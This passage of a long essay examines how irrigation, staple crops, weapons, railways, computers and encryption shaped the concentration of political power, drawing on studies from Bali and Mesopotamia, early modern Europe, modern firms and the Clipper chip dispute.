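Rice farmers on Bali run an intricate irrigation system without a central office to direct it. The American anthropologist Stephen Lansing described the system in *Priests and Programmers* (1991). Farmers who share a canal belong to an association called a *subak*. Subaks along the same stretch of river share a water temple, where their representatives agree on a planting calendar.

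The planting calendar has to balance the risk of water shortages against the risk of pests. If everyone plants at once, everyone needs water in the same weeks and the farmers downstream run short. If they plant at different times, rats and insects always have a ripening field nearby to move to.

Lansing and the economist John Miller reduced the problem to a game between an upstream and a downstream farmer. Suppose a full harvest is worth 10, pests reduce each farmer's harvest by 4 if they plant at different times, and the water shortage reduces the downstream harvest by 3 if they plant together. Planting together then gives 10 upstream and 7 downstream, and planting apart gives 6 each, so both prefer to plant together. If the shortage reduces the downstream harvest by 5, the downstream farmer gets only 5 from planting together and would rather plant apart. The upstream farmer would then lose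 4 to pests, and so has good reason to let more water through.

The upstream farmer holds a *choke point*, a scarce input or place that a technology depends on, so whoever holds it can control the technology. This does not make the upstream farmer a ruler, because the downstream farmer can do harm in return. This mutual restraint works as long as pests are a serious enough threat.

In the 1970s the Indonesian government unintentionally tested an alternative to temple scheduling when it urged farmers to plant new, fast-growing rice as often as they could, regardless of the temple calendar. Water shortages and pest outbreaks followed, and many farmers went back to the temple schedules. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer later simulated 172 subaks on two rivers. In the simulation, each subak copied the calendar of the neighbour with the best harvest, and a pattern much like the real temple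 network emerged without anyone planning it.

Bali had kings, and the anthropologist Brigitte Hauser-Schäublin has argued that they did more for irrigation than Lansing suggests. Bali's rivers are also short and steep, so Wittfogel could have classed its irrigation works with Japan's. The temples refute the idea that complicated irrigation always needs a bureaucracy, but they are weaker evidence about a canal that crosses a desert.

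Bentzen and colleagues grant that farmers can run irrigation themselves, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented in *Governing the Commons* (1990). But they argue that such systems depend on constant bargaining, tend not to last, and tempt rulers to seize them, since a few guards near the source can control all the water below. Some of Ostrom's cases did last, however. Irrigators near Valencia, Spain, were writing their own rules in 1435, and their successors still settle water disputes in their own court.

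### Irrigation and autocracy today

Case studies cannot settle how common Wittfogel's pattern is, because each side can choose cases that support it. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) looked for the pattern across modern countries. They measured how much each country stood to gain from irrigation, whether or not anyone there had irrigated. Simply comparing irrigated and unirrigated countries would mislead, since autocrats may build more canals and rich democracies can afford more pumps.

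The measure uses estimates by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which divides the world's land into small squares. For each square, it calculates the harvest that the soil, sunshine, temperature and rainfall would allow, and the harvest if the crops had all the water they could use. The measure excludes squares that are too dry to farm and have no water source nearby. A country's irrigation potential is the share of its farmable land where irrigation would more than double the yield. Egypt scores 1, Jordan 0.54 and Britain 0. Because the measure depends on natural conditions rather than on canals a despot might have ordered, it rules out reverse causation.

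Countries whose farming depended on irrigation scored about six points lower on polity2, a 21-point scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). The working paper, which put the gap at seven points, uses Algeria and Turkey as examples. Algeria, with high irrigation potential, scored 2 in 2010, while Turkey, with very little, scored 7. Turkey has since become much less democratic without any comparable change in its climate, so irrigation is at most one influence among several.

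Bentzen and colleagues found a similar pattern across regions within countries, which matters because such regions share a national government and much of their history. In surveys, people in regions with full irrigation potential rated democracy lower, but only by about 0.06 on a four-point scale. This is weak support for the claim that irrigation has a large effect on how people are governed.

The working paper has more direct evidence on who held power in older societies. It covers 770 farming societies that ethnographers described, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In 40 of them, an elite held its position because it controlled scarce resources, above all land. Full irrigation potential raised the chance of such an elite by between 13 and 33 percentage points, depending on which other differences between societies the analysis took into account. The effect was positive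 in every version of the analysis, but its size is uncertain because there were only 40 such cases.

Many dry countries with big rivers are also Muslim or rich in oil, so the design cannot rule out every other explanation. The result held after an adjustment for oil. In one draft, adjusting for the Muslim share of the population cut the estimate from 5.8 points to 3.7, although religion may itself partly reflect how people in dry regions lived. The gap was about twice as large among countries that Europeans never colonised as among former colonies, which suggests that later events can weaken any effect of irrigation.

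Even if irrigation accounts for all six points, they do not confirm Wittfogel's chain. Bentzen and colleagues attribute the effect to landed elites who monopolised water and farmland and later had the means to resist democracy. Irrigated land is valuable, compact and easy to guard, and a landlord who knows how much water a plot received can tell whether the tenant is hiding part of the crop. In the Punjab of the early 1920s, districts with more canal irrigation had more land farmed by tenants. On this account, irrigation concentrated power among landlords and did not require a central bureaucracy. The paper also does not address how states began.

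### When the rivers moved

Allen and colleagues took up that question with evidence from southern Iraq, where some of the first states formed. They distinguish cooperative theories, in which people accept a government because it solves a problem they cannot solve separately, from extractive theories, in which a powerful group sets up a government to take what others produce. Both can explain why states arose in fertile places, so testing them requires a situation in which their predictions differ.

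Shifts in the courses of rivers make it possible to test why governments form. Around 2850 BCE, floodwater from the mountains of what are now Turkey and Syria broke through a river's banks and took a new course across the nearly flat plain. Counting later shifts, the rivers moved 30 to 40 kilometres on average. Farmers who had watered their fields directly from the river were left with desert. They could leave, take up herding, or dig a canal long enough to need the work of several *lineages*, the large kin groups that had until then managed their own affairs. New states should have appeared where the river left if governments form to solve common problems, but where it still flowed and there was a harvest to take if they form to extract wealth.

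The researchers divided the plain into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres across, and used archaeological surveys to trace settlements, canals, public buildings and states through five periods from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They then compared squares that lost their river with squares whose access to water did not change, both before and after the river shifted. Before the shift, the two groups had been developing in similar ways.

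| Outcome | Effect of losing the river |
|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | +13 percentage points |
| Square has a canal | +12 points |
| Nearest city has a defensive wall | +10 points |
| Nearest city has records of tribute | +22 points |

These are large effects, since only 24% of squares belonged to a state in the period of the shift. The whole increase in state membership came from new states such as Nippur, Adab and Umma, not from the expansion of older ones like Uruk. The effect was 18 points where many people had lived before the shift and only 2 where few had. It also appeared only where villages lay along the slope of the land, so that one canal could serve several of them. Losing the river made no difference where each village would have needed its own canal. This pattern would be expected if the need to work together produced the states.

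The surviving clay tablets fit this reading. The word *lugal*, literally "big man" and later "king", appears in them only after the shift. The lugal seems to have had little direct authority over individuals. He worked through the heads of lineages, who probably made decisions together with assemblies and then organised the labour themselves. If this is right, the first kings of the plain were far weaker than the sovereign Hobbes argued for.

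The evidence comes from one river shift and five new states, so it is thinner than the number of squares suggests. Allen and colleagues' result held when they allowed for neighbouring squares resembling each other. It also held when they set aside their reconstructed borders, which are partly guesswork, and counted only public buildings.

Tribute is harder to interpret because the study infers it from the survival of tablets in the nearest city, and a record of delivered grain does not show whether the farmer gave it willingly. The test also assumes that people seeking tribute go where the harvest is largest. They might instead prefer places that farmers cannot easily leave, such as a single canal in a desert. That possibility weakens the case against extraction, though it does not explain why the effect depended on how the villages were arranged.

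### Crops that a tax collector can seize

In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali defend an extractive theory in which the kind of crop matters most. They imagine two farming communities. One grows cassava, a root that people can dig up at any time of year but that rots soon afterwards. This community produces more than it needs, but a tax collector would find little to carry away. The other grows grain and has nothing to spare. Its whole harvest ripens within a few weeks and is then stored, so the collector can take a share, even if some people go hungry. A food surplus is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a ruling class to live off farmers.

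In a catalogue of 1,267 pre-colonial societies, people tended to grow grain where it yielded much more than roots and tubers, and their societies tended to have more levels of authority above the village. Societies that lived on roots had about as little hierarchy as those that did not farm. The fertility of the land made no difference to hierarchy once the analysis accounted for grain's higher yield.

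Societies that grow grain may differ in other ways too, so Mayshar and colleagues also used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. This exchange changed which crops grew best in most of the 159 countries they studied. Hierarchy increased where the new crops raised the advantage of grain over roots, but not where they only made the land more productive. Mayshar summarizes the conclusion in the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022): "When it became possible to appropriate crops, a taxing elite emerged". But the study's measure of hierarchy counts levels of authority, not despotism, so a federation of villages under an elected council would count as more hierarchical than the same villages on their own.

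This theory and the findings from Iraq explain different things, although they seem to conflict. Barley was the main crop all over the southern plain, so it cannot explain why states formed only in the squares that the river left. People who lived on roots also had problems in common but formed few states, which a shared need for canals cannot explain. Grain may have made it possible to support a government, and the loss of the river may have given people a reason to want one. Farmers who agreed to pay a coordinator in barley would have been paying in the form that is easiest to take by force.

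### From coordinator to despot

A government that began by agreement may not continue to rule by agreement. Allen and colleagues point out that a government able to enforce cooperation can use the same power to repress. Historians of Mesopotamia find that from about 2000 BCE, roughly eight centuries after the river moved, assemblies lost their role in decisions and slavery became more important.

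This could happen without any change in the canal. Suppose a farmer grows 10 units of barley with canal water and could live on the equivalent of 6 as a herder. A ruler who takes more than 4 will lose the farmer. If the population then grows and herds fill the pastures, so that herding is worth only 2, the ruler can take up to 8. The farmer still has reason to stay, but most of the canal's benefit now goes to the ruler. Lineages that can stop work together may hold the tribute down, so a ruler who wants more has a motive to weaken them and their assemblies.

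Later rulers of Iraq, including those of large empires, continued to provide canals. Across six river shifts between 5000 BCE and 1950 CE, losing the river raised the chance of a canal by 11 percentage points. The effect also appears in the later shifts, when states already governed most or all of the plain. Allen and colleagues take this as a sign of some reciprocity between rulers and ruled. However, a purely selfish ruler would also have repaired the canals, because farmers needed water to grow the grain they paid as tribute. A ruler with revenue from elsewhere would not have that motive.

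## Cannon, muskets and the European state

How much a ruler can take from people depends partly on whether they can fight back. In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell expected despotism when the most important weapon of an age was expensive or hard to make, and thought ordinary people had a chance when it was cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", provided that there is no defence against it.

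Orwell applied the rule within and between countries. He credited the musket, which craftsmen almost anywhere could make, with the success of the American and French revolutions. Cheap, easily smuggled rifles later let Boers, Moroccans and Ethiopians fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. The weapons that followed needed heavy industry, and by his count the number of states able to fight a large-scale war fell from five in 1939 to three in 1945.

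He allowed for exceptions, and some are large. The musket he considered democratic was the flintlock, which European infantry carried throughout the eighteenth century, including the armies of Peter the Great and Frederick the Great, neither of whom ruled by popular consent. The Americans won with the help of warships as well as muskets, and warships were among the most expensive weapons of the day. A French fleet helped them trap a British army at Yorktown in 1781.

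The rule also assumes that each age has one dominant weapon. European armies fought with cheap muskets and costly cannon at the same time, and the two could have had opposite political effects.

### The price of war

A medieval lord with a good castle could defy a king for a year or more. Cannon, which spread after 1400, could break the same walls within hours. Italian engineers then developed a new kind of fortress, the *trace italienne*, whose brick-faced banks of earth could withstand cannon fire. These fortresses were so expensive that Louis XIV of France supposedly asked whether the one at Besançon was made of gold. Winning a battle no longer secured a territory full of them, so wars lasted longer, and governments began to keep paid, trained soldiers all year round. The historian Geoffrey Parker, developing an idea of Michael Roberts, described these changes as a military revolution.

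The sociologist Charles Tilly concluded that states made war and war made states. A king who wanted a modern army needed money, and to raise it he needed officials to assess property, collect taxes and keep accounts. These officials made the next war easier to pay for. Rulers who could not raise the money lost territory to those who could.

Tilly's account does not explain why medieval Europeans, who also fought constantly, did not build such states. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, argue that war builds states only once money decides who wins. In their model, if one ruler collects 2 units of tax and an otherwise equal neighbour collects 1, the richer ruler wins a war with probability 2^λ/(2^λ + 1), where λ measures how much money matters in war. The winner takes the loser's revenue. The table leaves out the damage war does.

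| λ | Richer ruler's chance of winning | Richer ruler's expected revenue after a war (now 2) | Poorer ruler's expected revenue after a war (now 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 2.67 | 0.33 |

When money makes no difference in war, the poorer ruler gains by attacking, and raising more tax mainly makes a ruler a better target. When λ is 3, a ruler who falls behind can expect to lose two-thirds of his revenue. But to collect more, he must take taxation away from local lords by buying them off or fighting them. In a country with few strong lords, this is worth doing. In a divided country, the ruler may sensibly give up, because he would probably lose even after an expensive reform.

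To test the model, Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles from 1500 to 1800. Before 1650 the side with more revenue won less than half the time. After 1650 it won more often than its opponent, and its chances improved with the size of its advantage. This contrast is uncertain, because only 38 battles from before 1650 had all the data for the full statistical comparison, against 215 from later, and the estimated effects of revenue in the two periods are too imprecise to tell apart. If the change is real, it came some two and a half centuries after cannon began to spread, so cannon alone cannot explain it. Fortresses, standing armies and permanent navies had also made war more expensive.

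Taxes rose steeply over the same centuries, though not everywhere. The English state collected the equivalent of 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages per person each year in 1500, and 15.5 days' worth by the late eighteenth century. In the Ottoman Empire the figure fell from 1.7 to 1.5.

Divided countries did fall behind. Gennaioli and Voth measured division by a country's area, its ethnic mix and the number of separate states on its territory in 1300. Before 1650, the tax burden fell from one half-century to the next in an eighth of cases among divided countries and in none among cohesive ones. After 1650, it fell in a third of cases among divided countries and an eighth among cohesive ones. Their main regressions have only 53 observations, so a few countries could change these proportions a good deal. They present the pattern as consistent with their theory but don't claim to have proved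 the cause.

War did little to build states in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, according to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation*. Researchers have suggested that war builds states only under certain conditions, such as a dense population, a cohesive society or a government that is already fairly capable.

Gunpowder was not essential to centralisation either. During China's Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BCE, the kingdom of Qin registered its households, conscripted its peasants and ruled through appointed officials, and by the end of the period it had conquered all its rivals. Gennaioli and Voth list this period among the times when frequent war failed to produce centralised states, but Qin makes it a doubtful example.

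### Four constitutions and the same guns

A larger tax office increases state capacity, but it does not necessarily concentrate power. France, England, the Dutch Republic and Poland all faced cannon, fortresses and professional armies, but they had very different systems of government.

French kings called no national assembly between 1614 and 1789. They raised much more tax than before, but they never gained the control over taxation that the word "absolutism" suggests. Private contractors, known as tax farmers, still collected much of the revenue when the Revolution began, and many privileged groups were exempt.

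In England, Parliament controlled taxation after 1688, and the government replaced tax farmers with its own customs and excise officials. By 1780 Britain had about a third of France's population but 188,000 soldiers and sailors to France's 268,000. Gennaioli and Voth cite research showing that governments under constitutional limits generally taxed more than absolutist or fragmented ones between 1650 and 1913. They explain this with a model in which local elites resist central taxation less if they have a secure share of the revenue. The most expensive weapons of the age therefore gave an advantage to a government that its taxpayers could restrain.

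The Dutch Republic had no king and left most authority with its seven provinces. Costly fortresses helped its towns hold out against Spain, a much larger monarchy, so expensive military technology could also protect a small, rich federation. In 1700 the Republic had 176,000 soldiers and sailors from a population of about two million. It could not sustain a force of that size, and by 1780 it had 49,000. Still, the Republic lasted two centuries, until French armies ended it in 1795.

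Poland was the only one of the four that failed. Its assembly of nobles, the *sejm*, could act only by unanimous agreement, and this rule defeated attempts at reform. The Polish state's revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only 5% of it by 1780. Russia, Prussia and Austria began dividing the country among themselves in 1772. The Poles abolished the unanimity rule in 1791, but Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the three powers had taken the rest of the country.

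Military competition punished governments that could not reach decisions, but it did not require them to let one person decide. England divided its main powers and still became one of the strongest states in Europe, contrary to Hobbes's view that a state with divided powers cannot survive. Hobbes could have cited Poland as proof, but the two countries made decisions differently. A single deputy in the sejm, Poland's parliament, could block a tax, while a majority in England's Parliament could commit the whole country to one. The Dutch provinces also had vetoes, but Holland paid more than half of the common budget and could usually get the others to agree.

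### Armies of millions

Muskets might still have dispersed power in another way. Almost anyone can learn to fire one, so adding musketeers makes an army stronger, and a ruler who needs many people to fight may have to offer them something in return. On this argument, the price of the weapon matters less than how many people are needed to fight with it.

For most of the musket's history, though, rulers did not need many of their own people as soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) gives figures for the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In wartime these powers averaged 1.8% of their population under arms in the seventeenth century, 1.6% in the eighteenth and 1.7% in the nineteenth. Recruiters looked mainly for men too poor to refuse, or went abroad. About half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers were foreigners, as were more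 than four-fifths of the men under Swedish command in some battles late in the Thirty Years' War. A government with enough money could hire an army without bargaining with its subjects.

Food also limited the size of armies. Wagons could not carry enough to feed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, so armies lived off the land they crossed. Napoleon's armies were known for their speed, and they kept moving partly because they would otherwise have starved.

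Many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution, when France declared in 1793 that every citizen could be called on to defend the nation. Onorato and colleagues found no general increase in army size among the great powers after 1789. France had 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its previous peak, but they made up only 2.7% of the population, and the share dropped to 1.7% a year later. Napoleon again let rich men pay substitutes to serve for them. In the First World War, by contrast, France mobilised more than five million men, over 15% of its population.

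Railways made armies of that size possible because trains could carry soldiers and their supplies. France first used them on a significant scale in its Italian campaign of 1859. After that year, wartime armies averaged about two million more soldiers, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. When Onorato and colleagues controlled for track length, most of the increase in army size after 1859 disappeared.

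Governments that wanted big armies may have built more railways, which would make railways seem to have increased army size more than they did. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting war tended to take control of railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which could not use trains at sea. Between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, the navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by 1,231%. Other changes could have favoured armies over navies, but the comparison at least rules out explanations that would apply equally to both.

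If railways were the cause, the history is the opposite of what Orwell's rule would predict. Governments came to depend on the mass of their citizens when they acquired railways, which were among the most expensive projects of the industrial age. Two centuries of cheap muskets had not had that effect.

### Conscripts and the vote

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) gives one reason why people who had to fight might have gained political rights in return. A mass army works only if conscripts make an effort in battle, and men with a stake in the state have more reason to. In *Democracy and International Conflict*, Vesperoni suggests that elites had a more calculating motive. Poorer voters bear less of the tax cost of weapons, so giving them a say over military spending could help a country arm against its rivals.

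*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the connection between conscription and voting rights across countries since the Napoleonic Wars. It covered 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and governments extended the vote 47 times in that sample. Without conscription, the estimated chance of an extension in any year was about 1.5%, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime.

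Governments may have given soldiers the vote in return for their service or because they feared them. If fear was the reason, Ingesson and colleagues expected conscription to bring broader democratic reforms too, especially just after a war, when armed men come home. They found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even just after wars, which makes it more likely that the vote was a reward for service. Conscription also had no clear effect on votes for women, whom governments rarely conscripted. This makes it less likely that conscription was merely a sign of a general trend towards reform.

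There are still reasons for doubt. With only 47 extensions of the vote in all, the wartime estimate must rest on few cases. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and found robust evidence that governments extended the vote when nearby revolutions alarmed them, but only some evidence that war had the same effect. The two explanations are compatible, since a government at war may have more to fear from unrest.

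Ingesson and colleagues use Germany and Britain as illustrations, but both are mixed evidence. Otto von Bismarck gave men the vote in the new German Empire in 1871, after the war with France, but he had already done so in the North German Confederation in 1867. By then Prussia had had broad conscription for about half a century. The new voters could not remove Bismarck, because the chancellor answered to the emperor and not to parliament. Until 1918, elections to Prussia's own parliament also gave more weight to the votes of those who paid more tax. Britain widened the vote in 1867 and 1884 without conscription, introduced conscription in 1916, and gave all men the vote in 1918. The 1918 law also gave the vote to many women over 30, largely because of their war work.

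Conscription does not reliably protect an existing democracy. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscription suffered coups about as often as those without. Conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973, and Argentina had conscription during its coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976. Ordinary soldiers may dislike a coup, but to stop it they have to refuse orders together, and armies train them to obey.

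Since about 1970, the share of their population that great powers mobilise in war has fallen back to roughly its level before the railways. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to missiles and other accurate long-range weapons. The evidence is weaker than for railways, because great powers have fought few wars since then and the estimated effect of cruise missiles disappears when the two world wars are excluded. If missiles are the cause, an expensive technology has reduced the need for soldiers, whereas an earlier one increased it. Britain and the United States ended conscription without taking the vote away from anyone, so rights gained in an age of mass armies can outlast it. But these cases don't test what would happen if a government needed hardly any people to fight for it.

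### Cavalry, iron and larger states

The European evidence covers only a few centuries and a few dozen states. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues looked for the influence of weapons over a much longer period in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used data on 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE from Seshat, a databank of coded historical information. They tested 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, to see which predicted a society's size, levels of hierarchy and specialisation of government a century later.

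The strongest predictor was the joint spread of iron and cavalry. Other military technology, the productivity of farming and how long a society had farmed also had an effect. On this account, riders from the steppes north of the Black Sea and the Caspian made war more intense for the farming societies to their south, and larger, better organised states were more likely to survive. According to Big Think's report on the study, the maximum size of states grew thirtyfold after cavalry, from 100,000 to 3,000,000 square kilometres. Irrigation and the growing of grain had no consistent effect, which counts against both Wittfogel and the theory that grain created states because it was easy to tax. But recording only whether a society had irrigation shows little about how much that society depended on it.

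*Rise of the war machines*, another study based on Seshat, found that world population, contact between regions, iron-working and horse riding all had a major role in the spread of military technology. It found no major role for the size of a state or the sophistication of its government. This supports the view that better weapons came before large states, rather than that states developed better weapons because they were large.

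Seshat itself has attracted serious criticism, mostly over an earlier paper which concluded that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become complex. Beheim, Spicer and Willard (2019) objected to its handling of missing data and found that the result reversed after a minimal correction for beliefs being first recorded later than they arose. The paper's authors retracted it. Their revised version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, corrects the errors and reaches much the same conclusion. *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, by Ashtari, Muthukrishna and Spicer (2020), sets out concerns from specialists at a rival database about how Seshat's staff turned historical evidence into codes. *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, by Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues, defends the quality of the data.

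The dispute about missing data matters less for research on weapons than for research on gods, because swords and horse gear survive in the ground and beliefs do not. The 2022 study also estimated missing values many times over to allow for uncertainty. A larger problem is that other studies can offer little independent confirmation. In a 2026 review of the field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity drew on Seshat. Iron and cavalry also spread from neighbour to neighbour, so the 373 societies provide far fewer than 373 independent tests.

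Even if the result is right, it cannot settle Orwell's question. Warhorses were expensive and iron ore was common, so Orwell's rule would predict opposite effects for them, but Turchin and colleagues combined the two in a single variable. They also measured the size and complexity of states, not whether anyone could remove their rulers.

### Price and numbers

Orwell's rule best fits relations between states. Once war became expensive, poor and divided countries found it harder to stay independent, and Poland disappeared as a state. Even here the rule has limits. Orwell expected the atomic bomb to leave subject peoples with less hope than ever, but most of Europe's overseas empires broke up within about thirty years.

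The price of weapons doesn't reliably indicate who holds power within a state. Costly weapons forced governments to raise more tax, but kings and parliaments could both do that. Cheap muskets were as useful to Frederick the Great as to George Washington. Ordinary people seem to have benefited more when a government needed large numbers of them, and expensive technology could create that need as easily as cheap technology. But the need gave them only a chance to bargain. Qin's peasants and Stalin's soldiers served in enormous numbers and could not remove their rulers. When British men fought in the First World War, their country already had a parliament that could dismiss a government, and in 1918 they all gained the right to vote for its members.

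## Computers and networks: from the mainframe to surveillance in China

Rulers need information as well as soldiers. Tax collectors have to know who owns what, and secret police have to know who is plotting. For most of history this took large numbers of clerks and informers. Computers can do much of the work cheaply, which suggests that they should strengthen whoever holds central power. Yet informed opinion about their effect on power has reversed several times since the 1950s.

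### From the mainframe to the personal computer

In 1958 the American management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published a forecast called *Management in the 1980's*. Many large companies had let their divisions make decisions because headquarters could not keep track of everything. Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to solve this problem and large companies to recentralise. Top managers would take back the planning, and programs would replace much of the judgement of middle managers.

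About eight years later, Leavitt returned to the subject with Klahr in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They reported that information was moving to the centre but that decisions were not clearly following it. Some companies used a central store of data to make decisions centrally. In others, people at every level used the store to make the same decisions as before, or more of them. Middle managers had not disappeared. Zannetos and Sertel (1970) surveyed the literature in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* and found a full range of opinion on the question.

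Researchers who later counted middle managers found that computers had reduced their numbers in some firms and increased them in others. One explanation is that the effect depended on who already controlled both the computers and the main decisions. Top managers with that control used the computers to cut middle management, while middle managers who had it used them to add to their own ranks.

The people behind the first personal computers wanted the opposite of what Leavitt and Whisler had forecast. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, describes them in his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over*. In the 1960s computers were huge machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian enthusiasts, the "hardware hackers", shared much of the left's politics but loved the technology. They thought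 small, cheap computers could free people from large organisations. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

Barak sees AI as a return to the mainframe, since the most capable systems are again large, expensive and increasingly military. He worries that concentrated power could be the default but denies that it is inevitable. People and legislators, he argues, can still decide how much efficiency or safety to give up for individual autonomy.

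A computer's size is an unreliable guide to whether it concentrates power. Personal computers put processing power into millions of homes, but once people connected them to networks, they also gave companies and governments a convenient way to collect data about their owners.

### Information and communication inside firms

The early forecasters treated the computer as a single technology. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) distinguished between making it easier to look something up and making it easier to ask someone else. A century ago an ambassador could decide on war or peace because asking the government at home took too long. Fast communication reduced the job to something closer to a spokesperson's. Nurses, by contrast, gained authority because good information lets them treat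 many complaints without a doctor.

The theory describes a hierarchy as a way to reduce how much people need to learn. Staff learn to handle common problems and pass rare ones up to a superior. Suppose a question comes up ten times a year at a factory. If the plant manager needs 50 hours to learn to answer it, and each call to headquarters takes 6, it takes less time for the manager to learn (50 hours against 60). If a better network cuts each call to 3 hours, it takes less time to let headquarters decide (30 against 50). If new software then cuts the learning time to 20 hours, the decision moves back to the plant.

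To test this, Bloom and colleagues surveyed American and European manufacturers. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and allocated tasks. They matched the answers to commercial data on which technologies each firm used, and compared firms in the same industry and country. To give a sense of scale, they calculated what would happen if each technology became 60% more common, which was roughly the gap in computing equipment per hour worked between Europe and the United States.

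| Technology | What it does | Estimated effect of 60% wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning | Puts the company's records in one system | Plant managers' autonomy up 0.038 standard deviations |
| Intranet | Connects a firm's sites | Plant managers' autonomy down 0.040 standard deviations |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Helps workers solve production problems | Workers' autonomy up 1.6% |
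| Intranet | Connects a firm's sites | Workers' autonomy down 0.8%, though chance could explain this |

These results do not fit two of the simplest rival theories. Both kinds of technology should have centralised decisions if computers mainly helped bosses monitor their staff, or decentralised them if computers mainly helped plants coordinate with each other. The number of computers per worker had no clear effect, as one would expect if computers have both centralising and decentralising effects.

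Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been more likely to buy planning software, so Bloom and colleagues looked for differences in adoption unrelated to management style. Firms were more likely to use planning software if they were close to Walldorf, Germany, where SAP, its leading seller, has its headquarters. Intranets were rarer where regulation kept telephone lines expensive. Both comparisons gave effects in the same directions as before. The estimates for planning software were about nine times larger than the simple ones and very imprecise, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

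Bloom and colleagues consider the effects substantial, because a change of similar size in plant managers' autonomy would go with a 38% rise in the share of graduates on the staff. But the effects are small in absolute terms. Even a firm that went from no planning software to full use would increase its plant managers' autonomy by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, on the simple estimate. Delegation of this kind also falls short of dispersed power, because headquarters can take the decisions back and plant managers cannot dismiss the executives there.

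### The Clipper chip and PGP

Cheap communication helps a government conduct surveillance only if it can understand the messages it intercepts. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). Each user has two mathematically linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the owner's private key can unlock it. No telephone company or central office holds the private keys, so police seeking one can serve a warrant only on the people they are investigating.

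One of the American government's two responses was to treat PGP as a weapon, because export law at the time classed strong encryption as a munition. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, the MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book. The book could be legally exported, and anyone abroad could scan it and rebuild the program.

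The other response was the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the National Security Agency designed and the Clinton administration announced in 1993. Each chip had its own key. The government would keep a copy of the key, split between two agencies, which would release their halves to police with legal authority for a wiretap. This was a small-scale version of Hobbes's bargain, since it would protect citizens from every eavesdropper except the sovereign.

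The Clipper chip had a technical flaw. Every call had to carry a block of data that let the police identify the right key, and the receiving phone used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which did not take long with only 65,536 possible checksums. The police could not then unlock the encrypted call. The larger problem was that hardly anyone wanted the chip. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that American officials could listen to, and Americans could get PGP for free. The government gave up on Clipper within a few years and relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in 2000.

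The technology helps to explain this defeat. Software costs nothing to copy and the mathematics was already public, so the government had no single point at which it could stop encryption from spreading. Institutions mattered too, because American companies could lobby against the policy and programmers could challenge it in court. China's government uses the same mathematics but denies its citizens the same protection. It blocks foreign encrypted messaging services, and in 2024 it had Apple remove WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store, a point of control that did not exist when PGP was spreading.

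Officials had argued that public safety depended on access to encrypted communications. Yet without Clipper, the American homicide rate fell from 9.5 per 100,000 people in 1993 to 5.5 in 2000. Few criminals used encryption in those years, so the fall is only weak evidence that police can do without access, but it does show that a country can become much safer without a surveillance power its officials wanted. Nick Bostrom's case for watching everyone rests on crimes far more destructive than ordinary homicides.

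The dispute is still open in 2026. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal now encrypt the messages of billions of people by default, and no Western government has a general key to them. Governments have sought access by other means. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed that American and British agencies were collecting communications in bulk. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers instead of complying. In August American officials announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users. In November 2025, after more than three years of argument, European Union member states removed compulsory scanning of private messages from their common position on child abuse material.

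If a government holds a key to private communications, its enemies can steal that key. This security argument against central access has become stronger since the 1990s. In 2024 hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into American telephone companies and reached systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. American officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

### Could a central planner know enough?

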